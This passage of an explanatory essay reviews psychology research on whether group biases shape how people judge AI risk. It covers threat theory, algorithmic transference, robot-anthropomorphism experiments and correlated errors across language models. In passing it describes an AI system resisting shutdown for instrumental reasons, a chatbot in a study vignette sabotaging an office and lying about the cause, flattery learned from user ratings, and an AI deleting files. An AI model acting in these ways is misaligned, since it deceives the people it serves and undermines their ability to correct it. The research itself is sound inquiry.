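# Do intergroup threat biases distort how experts and the public assess AI risk?

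## What would it mean for group psychology to distort judgments of AI risk?

Intergroup threat is the perception that another group may harm one's own. Social psychologists have studied it mainly among human groups, such as natives and immigrants or religious majorities and minorities. A person's ingroup is the group they identify with, and an outgroup is a group they see as "them." People who feel threatened by an outgroup tend to dislike and avoid it.

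AI risk refers to the harms that artificial intelligence might cause, from lost jobs to a loss of human control over very capable systems. Nobody knows how likely the worst of these harms are, so experts and the public have to rely on judgment. People talk to an AI system, compete with it for work and sometimes speak of it as "them", although it is not a nation or an ethnic group. If they also respond to it as they would to a foreign group, group psychology may partly shape their beliefs about its dangers.

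Evidence that people have a group bias toward AI does not show that the bias changes their estimates of risk. Even if the bias does change them, the resulting estimates may happen to be right.

### Intergroup threat theory

The best-known theory in this field comes from the American psychologists Walter and Cookie Stephan. Their 2000 version, then called integrated threat theory, had four components, each a cause of prejudice. Realistic threat is a perceived threat to the ingroup's safety, jobs, resources or power. Symbolic threat is a perceived threat to its values, identity or distinctiveness. Intergroup anxiety is unease about dealing with members of the outgroup, and negative stereotypes are unfavourable beliefs about those members.

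In *The Effects of Feeling Threatened on Attitudes Toward Immigrants*, Stephan, Renfro and colleagues (2005) tested these components experimentally. Participants who read that an immigrant group had negative traits had worse attitudes toward the group than those who read about positive or mixed traits. Descriptions that aroused strong anxiety led to negative attitudes toward foreign exchange students, and empathizing with the students made those attitudes less negative.

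Later versions of the theory kept only realistic and symbolic threats, and divided each into threats to the group and threats to the individual. Demirtaş-Madran (2020), in *Exploring the Motivation Behind Discrimination and Stigmatization Related to COVID-19*, describes the four resulting types. A realistic group threat concerns the ingroup's existence, its economic and political power or its material well-being, while a symbolic group threat concerns its worldview. For an individual, a realistic threat is one of harm such as death, illness or economic loss, and a symbolic threat is one of lost honour, reputation or self-esteem. These categories apply fairly easily to AI. A translator who expects to lose clients to a machine perceives a realistic individual threat. Someone who thinks that machine-written music cheapens a distinctively human art perceives a symbolic threat to the whole group.

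The theory requires only that people perceive a threat. Meleady and Hodson (2022), in *Reductions in perceived COVID‐19 threat amid UK's mass public vaccination programme*, stress that the mere perception can damage relations between groups. In a 2004 German study, the perceived proportion of immigrants predicted hostility toward them, but the actual proportion did not. Makashvili, Vardanashvili and Javakhishvili (2018), in *Testing Intergroup Threat Theory*, cite that result along with evidence that actual conditions, such as a poor economy, also worsen attitudes. A perceived threat can therefore be accurate, and the translator may be right about the clients.

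Most of this work explains prejudice, which is an attitude, whereas a judgment of risk is a belief about what will happen. Stephan and Stephan (2016) do link the two in *Intergroup Threats*, where they argue that threat can activate cognitive biases and make people's thinking less effective. They also note that researchers have done the overwhelming majority of this work in Western countries.

### An experiment with an invented people

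Makashvili and colleagues tested the theory on undergraduates in Tbilisi, Georgia. They recruited 611 and analysed the answers of the 589 who were ethnic Georgians. Each student, believing the study was about the role of the media, read a page-long newspaper article about the "Abirians", a people the researchers had invented. One version reported a United Nations plan to settle the Abirians in Georgia and warned of competition for jobs and university places, higher taxes and the spread of hepatitis C. Another reported the same plan but focused on the Abirians' mixed religion, their support for same-sex marriage and their unfamiliar customs. The control version described the Abirians neutrally.

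The students then rated how willing they would be to accept an Abirian in various roles, on a scale where 5 meant the greatest distance. For close or important relations (a spouse, a boss, a child's teacher), the average was 2.82 in the control group, 3.39 after the article on realistic threats and 3.47 after the article on symbolic ones. For looser relations, such as neighbours and acquaintances, the averages were 1.68, 2.07 and 2.22. The effects of the two threatening articles did not differ significantly. The realistic threats had their clearest effect on the less religious students and no detectable effect on the most religious, while the symbolic threats showed the reverse pattern.

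The study's control article left out the resettlement plan as well as the threats, so some of the added social distance may come from the news that the Abirians were coming. The study also measured only social distance, not how likely the students thought a hepatitis outbreak was, so it cannot show whether the articles changed any estimate of danger.

Makashvili and colleagues point to a 2006 meta-analysis by Blake Riek, Eric Mania and Samuel Gaertner, which pooled 95 samples and found that people who perceived more threat held more negative attitudes toward the outgroup. Riek and his co-authors complained of a lack of experiments on realistic and symbolic threat. Without experiments, it is hard to tell whether perceived threat causes negative attitudes or results from them. A 2026 conference paper, *Group position and the genesis of threat*, adds that the theory does not explain how the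 perception of threat arises, and that the weight of each type of threat varies widely between countries and target groups. The theory gives good reason to look for similar reactions to AI, but it does not establish how strong they will be or whether they will appear.

### Homogeneity, projection and the case from incentives

Besides feeling threatened, people might bring other intergroup habits to their judgments of AI. One is outgroup homogeneity, the tendency to see members of an outgroup as more alike than members of one's own group. Demirtaş-Madran describes how sorting people into "us" and "them" leads observers to exaggerate both the similarity within each group and the difference between the two. Someone who judged AI this way might assume that a chatbot, a chess program and a weapons system all share the same character.

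Projection is using oneself, or people in general, as a guide to what others want. A study by Richard Nisbett and Ziva Kunda (1985), which *Thinking you're different matters more for belonging than being different* cites, found that people anchor their estimates of their peers' attitudes on their own. People may likewise expect an AI system to choose as they themselves would (self-projection) or as people in general would (anthropomorphic projection). Both are kinds of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits, feelings or motives to something nonhuman.

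Some of the main arguments for AI risk do not depend on AI systems being hostile or having human motives. One such argument concerns misalignment, which occurs when an AI system pursues aims that differ from what its developers or users intended. For instance, a system trained to win high ratings from its users might learn to flatter them instead of helping them.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that systems with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. A system that schedules trains cannot do so after someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on regardless of what it "feels" about people. Explaining why people fear outsiders does not by itself answer this kind of argument.

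### A threat score is not a probability

Researchers usually measure perceived threat by asking people how far they agree with a set of statements. Danbold and Huo (2022) quote typical items from earlier scales of symbolic threat, such as "Men put too little emphasis on family values". An average score of 5 on a seven-point scale of this kind shows how strongly a person agrees with the statements, not how likely they think any outcome is. Meleady and Hodson measured the perceived threat of COVID-19 with one question about how anxious people were, answered on a slider from 0 to 100. A person who chose 60 was reporting their level of anxiety, not a 60% chance of catching the disease.

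Some researchers also question what the agreement scales measure. Makashvili and colleagues suspect that common items measure prejudice a person already holds. Danbold and Huo object that many items measure only whether people think two groups differ, which assumes that difference alone is threatening. Their studies of White Americans and US-born students suggest it is not, because members of these dominant groups were fairly tolerant of current differences as long as they expected outsiders to assimilate later. Someone might likewise agree that an AI system has "different values" without feeling threatened, because they expect its developers to correct them.

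A risk estimate is a stated probability, or a ranked likelihood, of a specified harm from AI. Two people with the same threat score can give very different risk estimates. For example, one might resent AI deeply for its effect on illustrators and put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, while the other might enjoy using AI every day, feel moderately uneasy about jobs and privacy, and put it at 20%. A study that raises threat scores therefore has to ask participants for their risk estimates as well before it can show any effect on them.

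### When a cue distorts an estimate

A cue distorts a risk estimate when it changes the estimate without being evidence about the risk. One can test for this by comparing how likely the cue would be if the danger were real with how likely it would be if the danger were not. If the cue is equally likely either way, it gives no reason to revise the estimate, so any change it causes is distortion.

The test follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds, it reads:

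odds after the cue = odds before the cue × (probability of the cue if the danger is real ÷ probability of the cue if it is not)

Suppose a man puts the chance of a specified AI catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. He then sees a robot with a human face, feels uneasy and raises his estimate to 15%. Designers would put faces on robots whether or not a catastrophe was coming, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the entire five-percentage-point increase is distortion.

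Now suppose he doesn't see a face but reads that the robot outperforms people at a wide range of work. If such news is about 1.6 times as likely in a world where the danger is real as in one where it isn't, his odds should rise from 1 to 9 to 1.6 to 9, or roughly 15%, so this time the five-point increase is warranted. If the news is only 1.2 times as likely, he should move to just under 12%, and going to 15% would be an overreaction to genuine evidence.

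In practice, it is hard to agree on the ratio. One reader may think that a more capable machine can do more damage, while another thinks that skill at work is weak evidence of catastrophic risk, and the formula does not determine who is right. The ratio also depends on the harm in question. A machine's human face is no evidence that AI systems will seize power, but it may well be evidence that lonely users will grow dependent on the machine. Researchers have to name the harm before they can call a cue irrelevant.

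Distortion can also lower estimates. A charming face might move the same man's estimate from 10% to 6%, and that four-point drop would be as groundless as the five-point rise.

Angela Bahns, a social psychologist at Wellesley College, has shown something close to this with human groups. Wellesley College's *Study Reveals Latest Evidence That Prejudice Causes the Perception of Threat* describes how easily people can pick up a prejudice, which then leads them to perceive a threat. In the first experiment, 95 people watched a screen that repeatedly paired the name of one unfamiliar country, Eritrea or Mauritania, with unpleasant words and pictures, such as a snake, and the name of the other with pleasant ones. They then rated immigrants from the country with the unpleasant pairings as more of a threat to American jobs, safety and values. The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation,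 but the pairings had given participants no evidence about the immigrants.

In a later experiment, Bahns also gave participants a news article that described one of two groups as law-abiding and no burden on taxpayers. When the article was about the group with the unpleasant associations, participants rated that group as less threatening than the other. Relevant information could therefore outweigh associations that carried no information about threat. These experiments again changed threat ratings, so they demonstrate the mechanism without showing that it affects people's probability estimates.

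### Why bias is easier to show than error

An experimenter can detect distortion without knowing the true risk. She can show a robot with a face to a random half of the participants and a plain machine to the other half, then ask everyone for the probability of the same harm. Apart from chance, the two groups differ only in what they saw, so if the first group averages 15% and the second 10%, the face caused the difference. That difference is distortion if the face is not evidence of how likely the harm is.

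A survey cannot show that group psychology distorts judgments of AI risk just by finding that people who feel more threatened give higher estimates, because people with good reasons for a high estimate also have good reasons to feel threatened.

The experiment does not show which half's average estimate is closer to the truth, because there is no agreed value for the risk of an AI catastrophe to compare the estimates with. At least one of the two averages must be wrong, but if the true risk is 20%, the face moved people's estimates closer to it for a bad reason.

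When a question has a right answer, psychologists can test whether people's judgments are wrong. Rebecca Ponce de Leon, Jacqueline Rifkin and Richard Larrick told 368 heterosexual participants that 30 of 100 employees surveyed at a company were gay, or that 30 of 100 had green eyes, and asked what share of the company's 500 employees belonged to that group. The sensible answer is 30% either way. Participants were more likely to overestimate the number of gay employees than the number with green eyes, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Outnumbered*. The researchers compare this tendency to a smoke alarm. A false alarm does less harm than a missed fire, so people tend to overestimate whatever they find threatening. The estimate is still too high, even if erring in that direction may be prudent when deciding how to act.

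The green-eyed employees make this result informative because people overestimate small groups of every sort. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate*, analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries and found that people who are unsure of a proportion pull it toward a more central value, whether they are estimating the share of ethnic minorities or of Americans who own a washing machine. In their analysis, this general habit explained the estimates far better than bias against particular groups did.

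Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, reply that a pull toward the middle cannot fully explain the overestimates. When 45% of the faces in their experiments were Black, participants put the share above 50%, and a pull toward the middle should not take estimates past that point. Kardosh and Sklar attribute the excess to minorities standing out in perception and memory, but accept that both processes probably contribute.

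When people estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe, they are also estimating a small number they are unsure of. These studies did not test whether such estimates are pulled toward the middle in the same way. If they are, some people will overestimate AI risk for reasons unrelated to seeing AI as "them". An experiment on group cues would need a control like the green-eyed employees, such as an equally unfamiliar danger with no outgroup in it.

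## Do people treat AI systems as an outgroup whose members are all alike?

When researchers ask directly, people place algorithms outside their own group. In *Algorithmic Transference*, Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) showed 300 online respondents short descriptions of three people and three algorithms doing government work, such as calculating unemployment benefits. The respondents rated how much each one belonged to their own group, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The average rating was 5.34 for the people and 1.86 for the algorithms.

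This is weaker evidence than it looks, since most respondents would presumably give a household appliance a low score too. Wang and Peng (2023), in *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, argue that people treat something nonhuman as an outgroup only if it is similar enough and close enough to compare with themselves. In their example, people compare Berkeley's football team with Stanford's football team, not with Stanford's baseball team. By the same reasoning, AI becomes an outgroup when people find it humanlike and expect it to reach human ability soon.

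Wang and Peng surveyed 806 Chinese adults and found that those with more hands-on experience of AI identified more strongly with humankind, relative to how strongly they identified with their own nation. These respondents also tended to see AI as more humanlike and closer to human ability, and these perceptions statistically accounted for some of the link. The link held in a second sample of 981 people after the researchers controlled for how threatening respondents found AI. But both results are correlations, and people with a cosmopolitan outlook may take up new technology sooner.

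### Robots and prejudice among humans

An outgroup can make ingroup members feel closer to one another. If robots are an outgroup for humanity, thinking about them should make the differences between humans seem smaller. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) tested this idea in six studies with 3,312 participants.

In an initial survey of 181 people, those who were more anxious about robots were slightly less anxious about immigrants and about people of another race, religion or sexual orientation (a correlation of −0.18). The survey is weak evidence, because the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from each of their answers before fitting their statistical models, which can itself produce negative relationships.

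The experiments are more informative. In one, 323 people read either an article about robots taking over more and more jobs or one dismissing this as a fad. Those who read the first article marked 12% of the outgroups on a short list as a source of anxiety, while those who read the second marked 17%. The experiment had no neutral article, so it is unclear whether the first article lowered prejudice or the second raised it.

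In another study, 599 people rated members of four outgroups as possible in-laws, bosses, politicians, doctors and military commanders. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles, and this half rated the human outgroups about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half did. Thinking about the robot may have made them feel closer to all humans, but the outgroups could also have seemed more acceptable simply by comparison with a robot.

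In another experiment, 729 participants each acted as treasurer of an imaginary future community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among 30 workers, whose photographs and job titles they saw one at a time. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers an average of $4.67 less than White workers. When the community also included robots, the gap fell to $1.29, too small to distinguish from zero. The gap between Asian and White workers also narrowed, from $2.58 to $1.18, but that change was not statistically significant.

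Jackson and colleagues then tested whether a stronger sense of common humanity explained these effects. People who wrote a short essay about the growing robot workforce grouped themselves with about one more of twelve human groups than people who wrote about something else, but their prejudice did not fall overall. In the last experiment, which had 607 participants and used a different measure, people identified more strongly with humanity and rated outgroups more favourably. Across all six studies, the average effect on prejudice was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

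The same researchers also found the opposite pattern in data from 37 countries. Explicit prejudice rose more in the countries that had automated fastest over 42 years, partly because unemployment rose there too. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people may unite when they picture robots as a distinct kind of worker, but become more hostile to one another when they see automation only as economic change, as with supermarket self-checkout machines. If so, only people who picture AI as a group of agents treat it as an outgroup.

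All of these outcomes are attitudes among humans. The studies support the idea that robots can serve as an outgroup, but they did not measure what participants thought robots might do or how dangerous they considered them.

### When the machine is a teammate

If people see AI as an outgroup, they might treat an AI worse than a person. Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) predicted this in *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*. They preregistered the experiment, recording their prediction and analysis plan before they collected the data.

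The experiment was based on the minimal group paradigm, in which psychologists look for favouritism between people who differ only in something trivial, such as the result of a coin toss. Each of 500 participants saw a cloud of dots for a second and a half and guessed whether it contained more or fewer dots than a given number. The cloud always contained exactly that number. Participants then allotted points, which would supposedly become money, to another agent that had done the same task. They chose how many points it should get if its guess had matched theirs and how many if it had made the opposite guess. The agent was fictitious, but half the participants believed it was a person and half believed it was an AI.

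The researchers turned these choices into three scores from −12 to 12, where a positive score means favouring an agent that agreed with the participant. For the AI, the averages were 3.46, 3.04 and 1.26, so participants rewarded it for agreeing with them. They rewarded the supposed person about as much, with an estimated difference between the two conditions of 0.05 points (95% interval −0.52 to 0.61). Participants' trust in AI and familiarity with it had no detectable relationship to their scores.

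Each participant dealt with only one kind of recipient, so nobody had to choose between a human and a machine. Little in the task would have made participants think of the two as rival groups. Zhuang and colleagues also did not make clear what an AI would do with money. The experiment therefore shows that people do not automatically discriminate against a recipient because it is an AI, but they might still do so when humans and machines compete.

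Fraune (2020), in *Our Robots, Our Team*, assigned 81 students to teams of two humans and two robots, which competed at guessing prices. After each round, a player from the winning team chose how loud a blast of noise each of the eight players would receive. The students were told that the noise was about as unpleasant for the robots as for people. They favoured their robot teammates over their human opponents, although they favoured their human teammates most.

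People can define "us" as humanity, a team or whoever shares their opinion, and the situation affects which definition they use. Someone who follows the rivalry between the United States and China might see one country's AI systems as being on her side and the other's as a threat, in which case her outgroup is not AI as a whole.

### One algorithm's failure and the next

The evidence that people see AI systems as all alike is stronger. Longoni and colleagues ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants to test what people conclude about one algorithm when another fails. In the first, 205 people read a news story about a woman with cerebral palsy in Arkansas. The state had recalculated her home care and cut it from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the calculation and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm (or a person) in Kentucky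 was to make wrong calculations, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

The researchers call this "algorithmic transference". They found a gap of about the same size in a nationally representative American sample and among 202 people who worked or had trained in computing and high technology. In later studies, people who had read about an algorithm's failure were also less inclined to apply for a benefit if an algorithm would handle their claim.

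To find the cause, Longoni and colleagues asked 502 people to rate the similarity of either the algorithms or the people doing such work across the country. Algorithms scored 5.60 out of 7 and people 4.46. In a statistical model, this difference accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failure. Participants' knowledge of AI, measured with a 16-question test, made no difference to the effect. However, participants rated similarity only after predicting the second failure, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given.

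A second test avoids this problem because the researchers themselves changed how similar the algorithms seemed. They told some of the 403 participants that different states use different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. Without this information, participants rated the likelihood of another failure at 5.28 for an algorithm and 4.39 for a person. With it, the ratings were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that was no longer significant. General distrust of algorithms would not predict this result, since it should extend to varied algorithms as well.

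Participants also had good reason to expect less of the same trouble from the second algorithm once they learned that a different contractor had made it. So they seem to have assumed that algorithms are alike until they learned otherwise. The expected likelihood of failure also fell, from 5.39 to 4.30, when a person would make the final decision with the algorithm's help.

Every participant read about a failure, so the studies cannot separate the effect of the bad news from what people already thought of algorithms. In several of the studies, the researchers told everyone that 35% to 40% of benefit calculations were inaccurate, which should have made people's initial views more similar but may not have made them the same.

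Participants judged how likely a specified harm was, so these ratings are closer to risk estimates than psychologists' usual threat scales are. But the harm was a wrong benefit payment, which is very different from a loss of control over AI.

### The AI double standard

A faulty calculation is a failure of competence, but many fears about AI concern deliberate harm. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether beliefs about bad intentions spread in the same way. In their first experiment, 720 participants read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. Some read that the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software so that it could use the damage as an excuse for falling behind with its work, and its coworkers got into trouble as a result. Others read that it downloaded ordinary software and got on with its job.

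Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants or human personal assistants in general were to do various immoral things, such as breaking the law against an authority's orders. On a seven-point scale, the average for chatbots was 2.74 after the harmless story and 3.93 after the sabotage story, compared with 2.67 and 3.49 for human assistants. People generalised from one bad assistant to the rest whether it was a chatbot or a human. The increase was somewhat larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

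In the second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant was given a name, Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans instead of just assistants. After reading that an artificial Ezal had sabotaged the office, they gave AIs in general an average of 3.61 for immoral conduct, compared with 2.51 after the harmless version. But when Ezal was human, the sabotage barely changed the average for humans in general, which was 4.15 instead of 4.05.

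Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general. Manoli and colleagues describe their finding as judging AIs more harshly than humans, but that is true only of how much participants' views changed. So someone can overreact to one AI's bad behaviour and still think better of AIs than of people.

The researchers suspect outgroup homogeneity but did not test for it. They propose that the first experiment found no asymmetry because personal assistants, human or not, are a narrow category whose members seem much alike. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Longoni and colleagues, who did find a gap when they compared algorithms with people in a single narrow job. The two sets of studies also differ in other ways, including the kind of wrongdoing, so the conflict remains unexplained.

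Another explanation involves no bias. Suppose a woman has known 1,000 people, of whom 100 turned out to be dishonest. One more dishonest acquaintance raises the share from 10% to about 10.1%. If she has used only 10 AI systems and one of them deceived her, a second deception by a new system raises the share from 10% to 18%. She has less experience with AI, so she should learn more from each new case. An experiment could separate this explanation from outgroup homogeneity by comparing AI with a human group that participants know equally little about.

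### Good performance spreads too

In an experiment reported in *Are all robo-advisors the same?* (Cha and Xiao, 2025), investors saw robo-advisors, which are programs that give automated investment advice, as more alike than human financial advisers. They also drew stronger conclusions from one robo-advisor's performance about another's, whether the first had succeeded or failed. This fits the idea that people generalise because they see AI systems as alike, since dislike of machines alone would explain only why they generalise from failure.

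Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect*. In four experiments, they also found that people generalise more widely from an AI's error than from a comparable human error. They attribute this to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes, which leads people to expect it to repeat an error that a person would correct.

That belief would explain why people expect the faulty program itself to fail again. But it seems they would expect a different program to fail only if they also assumed that it had the same fault or a similar one. The belief also does less to explain why a robo-advisor's success should raise people's opinion of other robo-advisors. Both this belief and perceived similarity may well contribute. An experimenter could test this by telling some participants that the second system corrects its own errors,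 others that it has a different maker, and a third group both.

### How one assumption can raise or lower a risk estimate

A simple model shows what happens to a risk estimate when someone exaggerates how alike AI systems are. Let *p* be the probability that a given AI system will do something seriously harmful, before any news arrives. Let *s* be the probability that a second system is so similar to the first that it will do whatever the first one does. Otherwise, the second system is independent of the first. Then:

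estimate for the second system if the first does harm = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

estimate for the second system if the first behaves well = (1 − *s*) × *p*

Suppose that *p* is 10% and that the systems are in fact not very similar, with *s* also at 10%. The estimate for the second system should be 19% if the first does harm and 9% if the first behaves well. A person who believes that *s* is 50% will instead estimate 55% and 5%. The first estimate is 36 percentage points too high, and the second is 4 points too low.

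These errors cancel out on average, because good behaviour is nine times as common as harm in this example. Exaggerating how similar AI systems are can therefore make people either too worried or not worried enough, depending on which systems they hear about. A newspaper will report the one system that deleted a company's files and ignore the nine that did their work, so someone who follows AI mainly through the news will tend to overestimate the danger. Someone who talks every day to a polite and helpful chatbot may instead conclude that a military targeting system is equally harmless.

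Nobody in the experiments above estimated the probability of catastrophe, so it is unknown whether either effect is large enough to matter for such estimates. But the robo-advisor results suggest that people can make both mistakes.

### How alike AI systems really are

The value of *s* is partly a question of fact, and sometimes it is close to 1. A company that serves a language model to millions of people runs many copies with identical weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. If one copy answers a certain question with dangerous medical advice, the others probably will too. Human clerks are never alike in this way. A person who hears that a model has failed is therefore reasoning well if she expects its copies to fail too.

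It is harder to judge how alike systems from different makers are. Longoni and colleagues thought it unlikely that government algorithms resemble one another, because each agency builds its own or hires its own contractor. That argument is weaker if the contractors all build on the same few language models, or on different models that make the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would give 33%. Among 349 models tested on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13%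 for random guessing.

Errors matched more often between models from the same company or with the same basic design. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. This suggests that models may grow more alike as they improve.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Even two students who had never met would choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. A mistake in the answer key would also add to the agreement, because good models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses the first problem with a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, it uses the wrong answers of all the other models to estimate how often two models would agree by chance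 on each question. It also separates how often both models fail from how often they give the same wrong answer when they do.

A comparison with people would be more informative, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) provides a rough one. It tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. The typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier work, not from people answering the same questions. This matters because some sets of questions produce more shared errors than others. For example, when something very unlikely happens, nearly every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

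Average correlations can also understate how often every model fails on the same question. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 15 leading models on a mixed set of 480 questions. All 15 were wrong on 16 of them, or 3.3%. A standard statistical model based only on how strongly each pair's errors were correlated predicted about 0.1%. On 200 harder questions, all the models were wrong on the same 3%, compared with a predicted 0.5%. The counts are small, but the gap remained when the researchers kept only one model from each company. A second opinion from another company's model is therefore less useful than the average correlation implies on the questions that every model gets wrong.

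*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks by how far their responses deviated from the desired ones. Most models deviated badly and on much the same tasks, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.90. The scores of Claude and Gemini, which deviated least, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and less than 0.20 with the rest. This runs counter to the finding by Kim and colleagues that better models make more similar errors, although their study used many thousands of questions rather than 62 tasks. How alike two models are probably depends on the task as well as the models.

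These measurements make it harder to dismiss the public's view as an illusion, because a person who thinks the main chatbots have similar weaknesses is largely right. But the measurements cover only language models, and "AI" also includes chess programs, spam filters and the software that calculates benefits, which may work on entirely different principles. The measurements also cover only wrong answers, not harmful aims. Two models that give the same wrong date need not share a tendency to deceive their users, so none of these correlations can substitute for *s* when the harm is sabotage or a loss of control.

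People may also underestimate how similar AI systems are. Kim and colleagues had some models grade the answers of others, as developers often do to save human labour. The graders scored less accurate models too highly, because a grader that would give the same wrong answer marks it as correct. Similarly, a user who is reassured when a second chatbot agrees with the first risks accepting an error that both make.

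## Does feeling threatened make people judge AI more dangerous?

If people see AI as an outgroup, they may also feel threatened by it, and that feeling may make AI seem more dangerous than the evidence warrants. To measure these feelings, psychologists have reworded scales of realistic and symbolic threat from immigrants and ethnic groups to refer to robots or AI. Studies of robots usually call symbolic threat "identity threat", meaning a threat to human uniqueness.

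### An android that outperforms people

*The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a robot seems more threatening when it looks human, when it outperforms humans, or only when it does both. A final sample of 311 Americans watched a four-minute documentary-style video of robots cleaning, driving and looking after the elderly, which included a one-minute interview with a robot. Some participants saw an interview with Geminoid HI-2, an android with hair, skin and clothes, modelled on its engineer. The others saw one with NAO, which has a human shape but is obviously a machine. The robot and the narrator said either that such robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, or only that they could do these things.

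Participants then rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with five statements about realistic threat, such as "robots pose a direct threat to human safety and wellbeing". Five more concerned identity threat, such as whether advances in robotics are "threatening to human uniqueness". All the statements were about robots in general. The four groups had these averages:

| Robot in the interview | Claim about its ability | Realistic threat | Identity threat |
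|---|---|---|---|
| Android | Outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Less humanlike robot | Outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| Android | No comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| Less humanlike robot | No comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 |

The android made robots seem more threatening than NAO did only when participants were told it outperformed people. Without that claim, scores on neither scale differed significantly between the two robots. The interaction between the robot shown and the claim explained about 2% of the variation in scores on each scale. Among participants who heard the claim, if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer of the android would have a higher realistic threat score than a randomly chosen viewer of NAO about 64% of the time. If the robot shown made no difference, this would be 50%.

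The android's appearance seems to have distorted people's judgments of threat, because it didn't appear to make them think the robot was more capable. In a pilot study, 85 other people watched one of the two interviews. They found the android more humanlike, but rated the two robots about equally capable of physical and mental tasks. A claim that robots have superior ability is relevant to how much harm they could do, so people weighing the evidence should have found such robots more worrying whatever they looked like. Yet the claim had no significant effect on its own, and viewers of NAO gave slightly lower realistic threat scores when they heard it.

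The result could still have an explanation other than bias. The pilot study did not ask about skills such as dealing with customers or passing for a person. A machine that looks human and works better than humans could take over more kinds of jobs, and the realistic threat scale includes job losses. Yogeeswaran and colleagues also used only one robot of each type, and they acknowledge that the two may differ in friendliness or repulsiveness as well as in how human they look, so a different android might not have had this effect.

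### When autonomy is a good reason to worry

In *Can we control it?* (2017), three of these researchers, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, then showed Americans a video of robots that were supposedly either autonomous and able to disregard human commands, or able only to follow them. Participants who saw the autonomous robots rated robots in general as more threatening on both scales, had more negative attitudes toward robots, and were more opposed to robotics research.

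A robot that can disregard commands is harder to control than one that can't, so participants had reason to become more worried. They may have become too worried, but the experiment could not show whether they did.

The same problem affects a larger set of experiments by Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. They told 2,702 American adults about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on at any time, and one day it decided to stop doing calculations and read about wind and heat instead. In the other version, it stayed off until someone needed it. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general was, using statements such as that AI may harm future generations.

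Three of the four experiments varied the AI's autonomy, and in all three, greater autonomy raised perceived harm. The increase was about 0.28 standard deviations among 254 people, 0.24 among 741 and 0.11 among 1,451, so the effect is probably small. Some of the increase may be reasonable, since an assistant that abandons its work for a goal of its own is a minor case of misalignment.

Pauketat and colleagues also varied whether Corion was sentient, meaning able to sense and feel. They described the sentient Corion as enjoying a cool breeze and staying content for a long time afterward. Sentience seems less relevant to danger, so an increase in perceived harm would be better evidence of distortion. The results were inconsistent. In the first experiment on sentience, making Corion sentient raised both perceived harm and support for banning advanced AI. In the next, it left perceived harm unchanged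 and slightly lowered support for bans, and in the last and largest, it affected neither.

One likely reason is that people assume a machine with feelings also acts on its own. In the experiment where sentience raised perceived harm, participants had read nothing about autonomy but rated the sentient Corion about 37 points more autonomous on a 100-point scale. The later experiments described autonomy separately, and the effect on perceived harm disappeared. The researchers also point out that ChatGPT had come out by then and changed the news about AI.

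Autonomy did not increase support for bans in any of the experiments, even though people who perceived more harm were considerably more likely to support them (correlations of 0.45 to 0.58). Making people more worried could still affect the policies they want. In the largest experiment, perceived harm rose by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. If support for bans had followed in line with the correlation, it would have risen by about 0.06 standard deviations, too little to detect even with 1,451 people.

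The autonomous Corion also made participants more likely to agree that robots and AIs deserve respect. In the first experiment, this effect was larger than the effect on perceived harm. Simple hostility toward an outgroup would not predict that. Participants seem to have treated autonomy as a sign that a machine matters more, both as a possible source of harm and as something that deserves respect.

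### Conspiracy theories about a shopping app

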